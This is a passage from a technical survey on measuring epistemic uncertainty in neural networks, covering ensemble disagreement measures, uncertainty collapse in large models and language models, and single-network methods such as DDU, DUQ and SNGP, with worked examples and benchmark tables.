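*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) shares Young's objection that disagreement between random seeds mostly reflects the training procedure. Its method trains each ensemble member for a different degree of mismatch between training and test data. One member trains on every image in a batch, another on only the half with the highest loss, and the rest on highest-loss fractions in between. With five members and batches of 128 images, they train on 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images.

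If the training set contains a few cats on grass, they will have high losses in a network that relies on the background. Learning another rule then reduces the loss most for the members that concentrate on difficult images. Wang, Faza and colleagues report that their ensembles were better than ordinary deep ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at deciding when not to make a prediction. But the method can't reveal a shortcut if the training data contain no exceptions to it, and some images have high losses only because their labels are wrong.

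### Pairwise divergence

The remaining alternatives keep the members' predictions and change only the formula. Schweighofer and colleagues start from the divergence between the prediction in use and the true class probabilities, which nobody knows. Mutual information takes a random member as the prediction and puts the ensemble average in place of the truth. But the average may be a prediction that no plausible network would make. They therefore also consider using another random member, since any member could be the true model. For an ensemble, this gives the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of different members:

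D = 1/(M(M − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ pᵢ(k) ln[pᵢ(k)/pⱼ(k)]

This measure has no upper bound. It is 4.50 for the sphynx, where the two members gave cat probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the members were more confident, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, it would rise to 6.89, while mutual information would rise only from 0.637 to 0.685. It is infinite if one member gives a class probability 0 and another gives it a positive probability. The objection about complete ignorance also applies to this measure, since it is 0.5 for the uniform belief and infinite for the belief that θ is either 0 or 1.

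Schweighofer and colleagues compared the measures on ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, averaging results over four image datasets. In one test, they kept only the predictions each measure rated most certain and averaged the ensemble's accuracy as the share kept varied from 50% to 100%. Mutual information scored 90.1%, pairwise divergence 89.8%, and random selection 83.0%. Adding average member entropy to pairwise divergence gave 90.3%, slightly above the 90.2% for predictive entropy.

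Average member entropy and the measures of total uncertainty did much better at out-of-distribution detection than any measure of disagreement. The disagreement measures did better when the unfamiliar images were slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, but this advantage disappeared as the corruptions became stronger.

Pairwise divergence also needs more computation, because five members form 20 ordered pairs and 100 members form 9,900. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) measured how strongly each score concentrates on a minority of images, on a scale where 0.5 means an even spread. For deep ensembles of five networks, the concentration of pairwise divergence was 0.781 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.775 and 0.591 for mutual information. These differences are small, and a concentrated score can still be high on the wrong images.

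### Variance and credal sets

Label-wise variance is the summed variance that Abe and colleagues used. It does not change when all the members' probabilities shift by the same amount, so it avoids the objection about location. The drawback of this invariance, as Toure and Stephens point out, is that the measure nearly ignores rare classes. A class with an average probability of 1% can have a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the members disagree about it.

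Their remedy is to divide each class's variance by twice its average probability. Jain and Bates add up these terms in their formula for mutual information, and each term is one class's contribution. Suppose two ensemble members put the probability of a dangerous disease at 0% and 2%, and that of a common condition at 49% and 51%. Both variances are 0.0001, but the disease contributes 0.005 and the common condition only 0.0001. The sensitivity to location that Wimmer and colleagues criticise therefore keeps disagreement about the rare disease from being overlooked.

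Toure and Stephens tested this on photographs of the retina, using 30 samples from a variational approximation. They wanted to refer uncertain cases to a doctor so that the system would not miss conditions that required treatment. Referring cases by the contribution of the serious grades reduced the risk of such misses by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Much of this gain may come from telling the system which classes matter, which a single total cannot reflect.

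A credal set is a convex set of probability vectors, all of which the user treats as possible without saying which is more likely. The simplest way to build one from an ensemble is to take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. With two classes, this gives an interval for the probability of one of them, and the interval's width can measure epistemic uncertainty.

| Probability of cat, two members | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence | Label-wise variance | Width of interval |
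|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.637 | 4.503 | 0.480 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.89 and 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

An interval from 0 to 1 has the greatest possible width, so complete ignorance gets the highest value, as Wimmer and colleagues want. The belief that θ is either 0 or 1 gets the same value, because the width depends only on the extremes. For the same reason, one outlying member can produce the same width as a nearly even split. If four members give cat a probability of 0.1 and one gives it 0.9, the width is 0.8, the same as if two give 0.1 and three give 0.9. Mutual information is 0.248 in the first case and 0.355 in the second.

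### Six measures on the same predictions

In their comparison of set-based and distribution-based representations, Wang and colleagues computed six measures from identical predictions, so that only the formula could make a difference. Besides mutual information and label-wise variance, they used a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total distance between the members and any single probability vector. The other three measures describe the credal set:

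- The entropy difference is the highest entropy of any vector in the set minus the lowest.
- Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.
- The generalised Hartley measure distributes a total weight of 1 over groups of classes, according to how far the set fails to separate them, and averages the logarithm of the group size.

With two classes, the last two both equal the width of the interval. The table gives the AUROC in percent for out-of-distribution detection, averaged over six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. The first two columns are for networks that classify photos of ships.

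| Measure | Ships, photos from other sources | Ships, corrupted photos | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 86.9 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| Label-wise variance | 86.6 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| Wasserstein distance | 88.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 87.3 |
| Entropy difference | 85.2 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 87.4 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 87.7 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
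| Generalised Hartley | 88.6 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |

The generalised Hartley measure was best in all four tests, beating mutual information by 1.6 to 6.4 points. The Wasserstein distance also beat mutual information in every test, although it uses no credal set. So the improvement did not require replacing the distribution with a set, and the entropy difference shows that this replacement did not guarantee an improvement.

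The choice of formula made little difference to accuracy when the models declined to make uncertain predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of the predictions they kept was 98.1% with mutual information and 98.2% with the Wasserstein distance, which did best. The models were already accurate, so changing which images they declined hardly affected the result.

The generalised Hartley measure is impractical when there are many classes because it requires a calculation for every subset of them. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have about 10³⁰¹. The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem. Wang and colleagues' results show that better summaries of disagreement exist, but they did not include average member entropy or the softmax entropy of a single network, so we don't know whether any of these summaries would have beaten entropy on the same images.

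## Does ensemble disagreement survive in large networks and language models?

A better formula for measuring disagreement is useful only if the ensemble members disagree. Several studies have found that they disagree less as networks get larger, even without more training data. Andreas Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. If the effect is general, low mutual information in an ensemble of large networks may reflect their size rather than low epistemic uncertainty.

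### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch starts with a case in which averaging alone causes the collapse. Each member of the ensemble is itself a group of M trained networks, and its prediction is the group's average. As M grows, every group's average approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce, so the groups come to agree with one another however much the individual networks disagree.

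Suppose half of all trained networks assign the sphynx a 0.99 probability of being a cat and the other half assign it 0.01. The table shows the terms of the entropy identity for a very large number of groups.

| Networks per group | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the groups | Mutual information between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.319 |
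| 4 | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.142 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.031 |

Every row uses the same networks and training data, and the networks' total disagreement stays at 0.637. As the groups get larger, more of this disagreement falls within groups and less between them. Someone who saw only the group averages would mistake the disagreement within groups for aleatoric uncertainty.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect on four noisy points from a sine curve, using ten groups of 1 to 64 small networks. Uncertainty fell as the groups grew, even in the gaps between the points. It also fell in groups of decision trees, so the effect doesn't depend on neural networks.

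In a larger experiment, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them in different ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. With larger groups, mutual information on house numbers from SVHN concentrated at lower values, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Mutual information fell both because more networks were averaged within each group and because there were fewer groups to compare. When disagreements are small, the expected mutual information between S groups of M networks is roughly proportional to (1/M)(1 − 1/S). Going from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve therefore reduces it by a factor of about 23, the product of 12 from averaging and 1.9 from having fewer groups. Scaling every value by the same factor would not affect the AUROC, so its decline probably comes from noisier estimates.

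### Wider networks trained on the same data

Kirsch's hypothesis, implicit ensembling, is that a wide network averages over its many internal units much as an ensemble averages over its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To test whether width reduces disagreement, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units at the smallest width. The AUROC values are percentages for separating images of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) from digits.

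| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothes | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 98.6% | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 84.8 | 85.1 |

Mutual information on clothes fell by about half from the narrowest networks to the widest, although the wider networks had no more information about clothes. It fell by about three quarters on digits, so the clothes stood out more relative to the digits and the AUROC rose slightly. Collapse therefore makes the size of mutual information misleading without necessarily harming the ranking. A threshold chosen for the narrow ensemble would miss many items of clothing if applied to the wide one.

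This experiment reproduces one by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who called the effect the "epistemic uncertainty hole". According to Christensen and colleagues, Fellaji and Pennerath found that epistemic uncertainty becomes small in larger models even when training data are limited. This is worrying because a large model trained on few examples should have a lot left to learn. Kirsch adds that Fellaji and Pennerath saw out-of-distribution detection get significantly worse as models got larger on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST.

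Christensen and colleagues tested EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They left three classes out of training to serve as unfamiliar images. Both mutual information and average member entropy fell as the networks grew, but mutual information fell faster, so its share of predictive entropy dropped to about 20% in the largest models. Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection improved at the same time. Adding ensemble members raised the share, partly because small ensembles limit how high mutual information can be when predictions are confident.

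The evidence that implicit ensembling causes the collapse is weaker than the evidence for the collapse itself. Kirsch took one wide MNIST network and searched for ten masks, each keeping only some of the network's weights. The search rewarded masks for differing from one another and for keeping the training loss low. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the original width. This shows that a wide network contains sub-networks that disagree, but not that the full network works by averaging them. The sub-networks' predictive entropy was also worse at detecting images of clothes than the original network's softmax entropy.

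Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says every initialisation leads to the same trained function. That holds only if the network's outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, some of the initial randomness remains after training at inputs far from the data, as in Young's linear models. Mutual information on clothes was the same at ×32 and ×128, which fits levelling off above zero better than falling to zero.

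### Graph neural networks

Networks can also agree too much because of their architecture. A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as junctions in a road network, or about whole graphs, such as molecules. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates a node using information from its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

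In well-known computer-vision experiments, ensembles assigned about 20% more likelihood to the correct test labels than single networks did. The gain was below 1% on graph classification tasks and typically about 5% on regression tasks. Mutual information, as a fraction of its maximum, rarely exceeded 0.1. On two datasets whose test data differed from the training data, errors grew but the gain in likelihood stayed below 3%. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results.

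The clearest failure came when the model filled in missing traffic speeds on a road network. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance for every location | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

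The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant, but its likelihood was worse because it was so overconfident. The Gaussian process also had smaller errors, which explains some of its lead. The Bayesian graph network had about the same error as the ensemble and a much better likelihood, so networks of this type can give better uncertainty estimates than the ensemble did.

Vieira and colleagues averaged the ensemble members' weights into one network to test whether the members had reached the same weights. The averaged network generally did worse than a single member, which suggests the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

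Vieira and colleagues attribute this agreement to smoothing. All members fit the training nodes, so they agree there. Message passing tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions, which keeps the members close to one another nearby too. To make this precise, they measure the energy of a set of predictions, which in the simplest case is the sum of the squared differences between connected nodes. If every member fits the training labels exactly and the average energy is at most ρ, then

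total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

where E is the lowest energy that any predictions fitting the labels could have, and λ is small when some nodes have poor connections to the training nodes.

If three junctions are in a row and the outer two have the same training label, the energy is twice the squared difference between the middle prediction and that label, so E is 0 and λ is 2. If ρ is 0.02, the variance of the middle prediction is at most 0.01. If only the first junction has a label, λ falls to 0.382, and the combined variance at the other two can reach 0.052.

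The theorem assumes smooth predictions, and training doesn't guarantee them. The largest gain in likelihood, roughly 14%, came from a dataset in which neighbours often have different labels, so a good model cannot smooth its predictions as much. This agrees with the explanation but is only one case. The bound also doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement is the right size.

### Reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty

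For language models, the most detailed study is by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its average cross-entropy loss is the sum of two terms:

average loss = average entropy of the true next-token distribution + average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's

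The entropy term is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence term, which is the reducible loss.

They justify the definition for calibrated models, in which tokens with a predicted probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for the rest of the distribution. A model that always outputs the overall token frequencies is calibrated, but it uses no information from the context. For any calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the model's output. Calibration seems a fair approximation here, since adjusting the confidence of 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, although such tests can miss some errors.

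This definition is broader than the usual one. It includes errors that more data would correct and errors that would remain even with unlimited data because the network is too small. Ensemble members of the same size can share errors of the second kind.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the part that an ensemble reveals from the part that it misses. They pool the members by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The spread is the average KL divergence from this pooled prediction to the members, and it satisfies

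average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the pooled prediction

The spread is the visible part. The loss that remains after pooling is the invisible part, because nothing in the members' disagreement indicates it.

Suppose two members output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), while the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1). The members' average reducible loss is 0.294. The pooled prediction is (0.620, 0.380), with a reducible loss of 0.202. The spread is the difference between these losses, 0.092, and accounts for 31% of the members' epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is close to the spread, at 0.086. To compare ensembles of different sizes, the researchers multiply the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members.

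### How the spread changes with model size

The study uses public models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, which contain models that differ only in their random seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also paired models of similar size from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen series, and trained small models that predict one character at a time. They tested the models on web text collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training.

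In every family, the spread fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread ≈ c · N^(−γ)

The invisible part followed a similar law with a larger exponent, α. The shares in the table assume an irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte of text, the lowest loss of any tested model.

| Family | Parameters | γ, spread | α, invisible part | Visible share, smallest model | Visible share, largest model |
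|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fits for Pythia and for DataDecide on C4 leave out the smallest models. The exponents were 0.118 and 0.276 for the Qwen pairs, and 0.082 and 0.170 for the character models. In the Delphi family, making a model ten times larger reduces the spread by 37% and the invisible part by 53%. Mutual information fell at rates similar to those for the spread.

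Pythia is the cleanest test of collapse because all its models were trained on the same amount of text. In the other seed families, the larger models also had more training data, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty even without collapse. From the smallest Pythia models to the largest, the spread fell by 37%. With an irreducible loss of 0.334, the members' reducible loss fell by 56% over the same range.

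### A falling share and a growing share

Christensen and colleagues found that disagreement made up a smaller share of uncertainty in larger networks, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a larger share. The two groups calculate this share differently. Christensen and colleagues divide disagreement by predictive entropy, which includes noise in the data, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues first subtract an estimate of that noise from the denominator.

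In the Delphi models, the spread fell from 4.6% of total loss in the smallest models to 3.6% in the largest, but after subtracting the irreducible loss, the share rose from 9.3% to 14.4%. For a calibrated model, the average loss equals the average softmax entropy, so the share of total loss resembles the one that Christensen and colleagues used. As a language model improves, more of its remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which should not be counted as epistemic uncertainty.

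The finding that the visible share grows therefore depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The trend would reverse in the public families if the true value were below 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. The plausible range lies above all these thresholds, but it assumes that the fitted curves have the right form. Total reducible loss might also follow a power law, which fits the data about as well. In that case, extrapolating both laws would eventually give a visible share above 100%, so at least one of them would have to fail.

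These results weaken the claim that falling disagreement is necessarily a fault. Larger Pythia models learned more from the same text, so their members had less reducible loss to disagree about. Even in the largest Delphi models, though, about 86% of the estimated reducible loss did not show up as disagreement. Extrapolation to a trillion parameters puts the share that does show up between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family. The study also does not separate errors that more data would correct from errors due to the size of the network, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is epistemic in the narrower sense.

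In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, disagreement about clothes fell by half, which is harder to explain as improved knowledge because accuracy barely changed and training on digits could not have taught the networks about clothes. Web text resembles what language models trained on, so averages over it are weak evidence of how an ensemble would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested four specialised kinds of text, including chess games and chemical formulas. The spread was higher on these texts and still fell with size, but the models may have seen similar text in training.

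### Predicting errors at individual tokens

An average share doesn't show whether ensemble members disagree more at the positions in a text where the reducible loss is higher. Testing this requires the reducible loss at each position, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues replaced the true distribution with the prediction of a stronger model, for example one with 30 billion parameters for the Pythia family, and measured the average KL divergence from that prediction to the members' predictions.

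They then tried to predict this divergence from the spread, from the softmax entropy of one member, and from a linear probe trained to predict it from one member's internal representation. The table gives the R² on new text for the largest models tested in each family. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

| Family | Spread | Softmax entropy | Probe |
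|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The spread did best in all four families. It improved relative to entropy as the public models grew, whereas one would expect the opposite if collapse had destroyed the signal. But on the character models, entropy predicted the divergence better at every size.

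The comparison favours the spread because the spread is part of the quantity being predicted. The members' average divergence from any reference equals the uncorrected spread plus the pooled prediction's divergence from that reference, by the identity for reducible loss. The spread also uses two or three models while entropy uses one, and the comparison omits the obvious control, average member entropy. The probe had only 1,152 positions to learn from, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well a probe with more training data could do.

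### Wording and knowledge

Softmax entropy has a further problem in language models, because it includes uncertainty about how to phrase an answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One model begins with "Canberra", "The" or "It", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but always names Canberra. Its entropy at the first token is 1.089 nats. Another model always answers with a single name, which is Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4. Its entropy is only 0.673 nats, although it is the only one of the two that is uncertain about the answer.

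Mutual information removes uncertainty about wording only if the ensemble members tend to word their answers the same way. If one usually starts with "Canberra" and another with "The", their first-token predictions differ even though both name the same capital. This mismatch is more likely in ensembles of models from different generations, such as the Qwen pairs.

One could instead sample several complete answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. This removes the entropy caused by different wordings, but a question such as "Name a city in Australia" has many correct answers. A model that knows the country well will spread its probability over several of them, so high entropy again doesn't indicate ignorance. Many question-answering tests avoid this problem because each question has one correct answer. The true distribution over meanings then has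 zero entropy, so any uncertainty about the meaning comes from the model. Image benchmarks without ambiguous photos also have one correct answer per input.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) report in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that Tomov and colleagues (2025) showed that existing uncertainty estimators become almost random when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial, as it is when a question has several valid answers. If so, a score's success on questions with one answer does not show that it measures a model's ignorance in ordinary conversation.

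### Cheaper ways to get disagreement

Training a large language model several times is expensive, so one obvious economy is to train the members together for a while and then let them continue separately on the same data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their character models. If the members share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of the spread that they lose is approximately

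0.857 · s^0.445

When ensemble members shared the first tenth of training, the spread fell by 31%, and when they shared half, it fell by 63%. Rewarding them for disagreeing raised the spread but made each member worse, so the ensemble's loss hardly improved.

LoRA ensembles, which keep one pretrained model fixed and train several small sets of additional weights, need even less compute. Their spread was a further two to four times smaller than that of ensembles whose members branched off at the same late point but updated all their weights. Low disagreement in a LoRA ensemble may therefore result from the shared pretrained model and not indicate low epistemic uncertainty. Pairing existing public models, as with Qwen, requires no new training, but the pair's disagreement also reflects differences in data and training methods.

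Grünefeld and colleagues avoid the ensemble altogether. They ask how much the probability of an answer would change if the model's weights changed slightly. As in Jain and Bates's formula for large training sets, the variance of that probability under the posterior is approximately

gᵀ C g

where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights and C is the covariance matrix of the weights. Estimating C requires training data, which the developers of large language models rarely release. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. Up to a constant, the variance is then the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². It requires one forward pass and one backward pass through an unmodified model. For an answer with several tokens, they use the gradient of the average token probability.

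The assumption is crude, but estimating C from the wrong text leads to underestimating uncertainty on the topics that text covers. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from 20 newsgroups and compared both shortcuts with an estimate from the full training set. Treating all weights alike gave a rank correlation of 0.979 with the full estimate, against 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates from a single subject area. In their tests on small synthetic problems, the squared gradient's rank correlation with Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 and tended to improve with model size.

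The results on language models were much weaker. The researchers added p(1 − p), as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, to the gradient term and tested how well the total separated wrong answers from correct ones. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the total had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, but only 0.63. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, its AUROC was close to chance. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about the weights is most informative when plausible answers conflict, and less so when the model has to recall a fact.

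Like softmax entropy, the method also tends to miss confident errors. With two possible answers, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so if the logit difference is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, the squared gradient is about 640 times smaller for the confident answer. A model that gives a wrong date a probability of 0.99 would therefore usually get a low uncertainty score, even though separately trained models might each have given a different date.

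## Can one network signal ignorance in another way?

A single network may contain a better signal of ignorance than softmax entropy, which uses only a small part of what the network computes. A ResNet-18 represents each image by 512 features. With ten classes, its output probabilities depend only on the nine differences between class scores, so the features can change in 503 independent directions without changing the entropy. A photo of a sphynx might differ from every training photo in one of those directions. Grünefeld and colleagues looked for signs of ignorance in the gradients of a single language model, with modest success.

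### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) to make use of this information. The method has four steps:

1. Train one classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. Its architecture has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch distances.
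2. Run the training set through the finished network once and record the features from its last convolutional layer. Compute the mean and covariance of these features for each class, which together define one Gaussian per class.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the feature density, q(z) = Σₖ q(k) q(z | k). Here q(k) is the share of training examples in class k, and q(z | k) is the density of z under that class's Gaussian.
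4. If the density is low, treat the input as unfamiliar and do not rely on the prediction. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to judge how ambiguous the input is.

Suppose the cat-or-dog app has two features, one for how cat-like the animal's shape is and one for how thick its coat is. Cats are centred on (2, 3) and dogs on (−2, 3), with a variance of 1 in each direction. Coat thickness doesn't help to tell cats from dogs here, so the last layer gives it no weight, and the cat score minus the dog score is four times the first feature.

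| Photo | Features | Softmax entropy | Logarithm of feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a tabby | (2, 3) | 0.003 | −2.5 |
| Blurred animal at dusk | (0, 3) | 0.693 | −3.8 |
| Sphynx | (2, −1) | 0.003 | −10.5 |

Softmax entropy picks out the blurred animal and feature density picks out the sphynx, so one network provides both signals.

Lee and colleagues had already fitted Gaussians to a trained network's features in 2018, with one covariance matrix for all classes. To get competitive results, they also had to alter the inputs, combine several layers and tune on out-of-distribution examples. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that these steps were needed because training had not kept the features of unfamiliar inputs separate from those of familiar ones. If the app's network had discarded coat thickness, the sphynx would have the same features as the tabby (feature collapse),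 and therefore the same density.

### The two-sided distance constraint

Spectral normalisation and residual connections are meant to encourage the network's feature map f to satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

for any two inputs, where d is a distance between inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs from getting the same features. The upper bound keeps a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which could make the network generalise badly.

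Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, and may then multiply them by a chosen limit. This gives the upper bound, but the lower bound also depends on the residual connections. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where g stands for the layers inside it. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, no block can shrink a distance by more than half. If all eight blocks of a ResNet-18 worked this way, together they would multiply any distance by a factor between about 0.004 and 26.

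This guarantee is weak, and it disappears if c is 1 or more. Hofman and colleagues set the limit to 6 when they tested a related method. A strict lower bound also cannot hold for all images. A CIFAR photo consists of 3,072 numbers and a ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so any continuous map from one to the other must give some different images the same features. For image classifiers, the two-sided constraint can therefore hold at best approximately, on the images that matter, although Mukhoti and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalisation produces it.

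Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which may be unsuitable for complex data. For example, two photos of the same cat taken a step apart can differ more in their pixels than photos of a cat and a ferret on the same sofa. Some other methods give the network an additional task, such as reconstructing its input, so that it has to retain information it doesn't need to predict the labels.

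### Why DDU keeps the softmax layer

The Gaussians also define class probabilities, by Bayes' rule, so one might expect them to measure ambiguity as well and make the softmax layer unnecessary. Proposition 5.3 of Mukhoti and colleagues explains why this generally fails. For a mixture with one Gaussian per class,

ln q(k, z) = ln q(k | z) + ln q(z)

Good class probabilities maximise the average of the first term on the right, and a good density maximises the average of the second. Computing each class's mean and covariance maximises the average of the two terms' sum, which does not necessarily maximise the average of either term.

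For example, suppose the app uses a single feature. Photos of cats cluster around 0 and photos of dogs around 10, each with a variance of 1, but 4% of the training labels are wrong. A photo at 0 then has a 4% chance of being labeled "dog". The table compares three mixtures with equal weights.

| What the mixture is chosen for | Centres | Variance of each Gaussian | Probability of "dog" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
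| Best density | 0 and 10 | 1 | about 10⁻²² |
| Best sum (the fit that DDU uses) | 0.4 and 9.6 | 4.84 | 0.00007 |
| Correct class probability at 0 | 0 and 10 | 15.7 | 0.04 |

The wrong labels put a few distant photos in each class, which widens the fitted Gaussians but barely lowers the confidence of their class probabilities. To give the correct 4%, the Gaussians would have to be so wide that they assigned high density to the gap between the clusters. Mukhoti and colleagues show the same problem on a synthetic dataset with three classes and 4% label noise, where the fitted mixture assigned no ambiguity to an ambiguous point. DDU therefore takes class probabilities from the softmax layer and uses the mixture only for density. Temperature scaling can then improve the probabilities without affecting the density.

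### DUQ and SNGP

DDU simplifies two methods from 2020 that also use a single network. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class in feature space. Each class's score falls exponentially with the squared distance to its centroid, and uncertainty is high when even the nearest centroid is far away. DUQ's training penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the input, whereas DDU uses spectral normalisation. The penalty takes much more computation because training has to differentiate a gradient.

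DUQ gives only one number, so it can't separate ambiguity from ignorance. In the two-feature example, the blurred animal at (0, 3) is 2 units from both centroids. A cat with an unusually thin coat, at (2, 1), is 2 units from its nearest centroid, so it would get the same uncertainty. Feature density would hardly separate these two photos either (−3.8 and −4.5), but DDU also provides the softmax entropy, which is 0.693 for the blurred animal and 0.003 for the cat.

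The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), by Liu and colleagues, replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. For each input, it produces a mean and a variance for the class scores, with the variance growing as the input gets farther from the training features. By default, SNGP shrinks the scores when the variance is high and then applies softmax. Suppose the cat score for an unfamiliar photo is 4 points above the dog score, but the variance is so large that SNGP divides the difference by 8. The probability of cat is then 0.62, the same as for a familiar but ambiguous photo with a difference of 0.5 and almost no variance.

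One could instead sample scores from the Gaussian process and apply the entropy identity to the resulting probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues object that this requires the covariance between the scores of different classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

### Scores against ensembles

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the three methods on the CIFAR datasets with the same Wide-ResNet architecture as their ensembles. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs. DUQ has no results for CIFAR-100 because its training did not converge on that dataset.

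| Training set | Unfamiliar images | DDU, feature density | SNGP | DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.9 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 91.1 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.5 | 85.7 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 83.1 | 78.9 | – |

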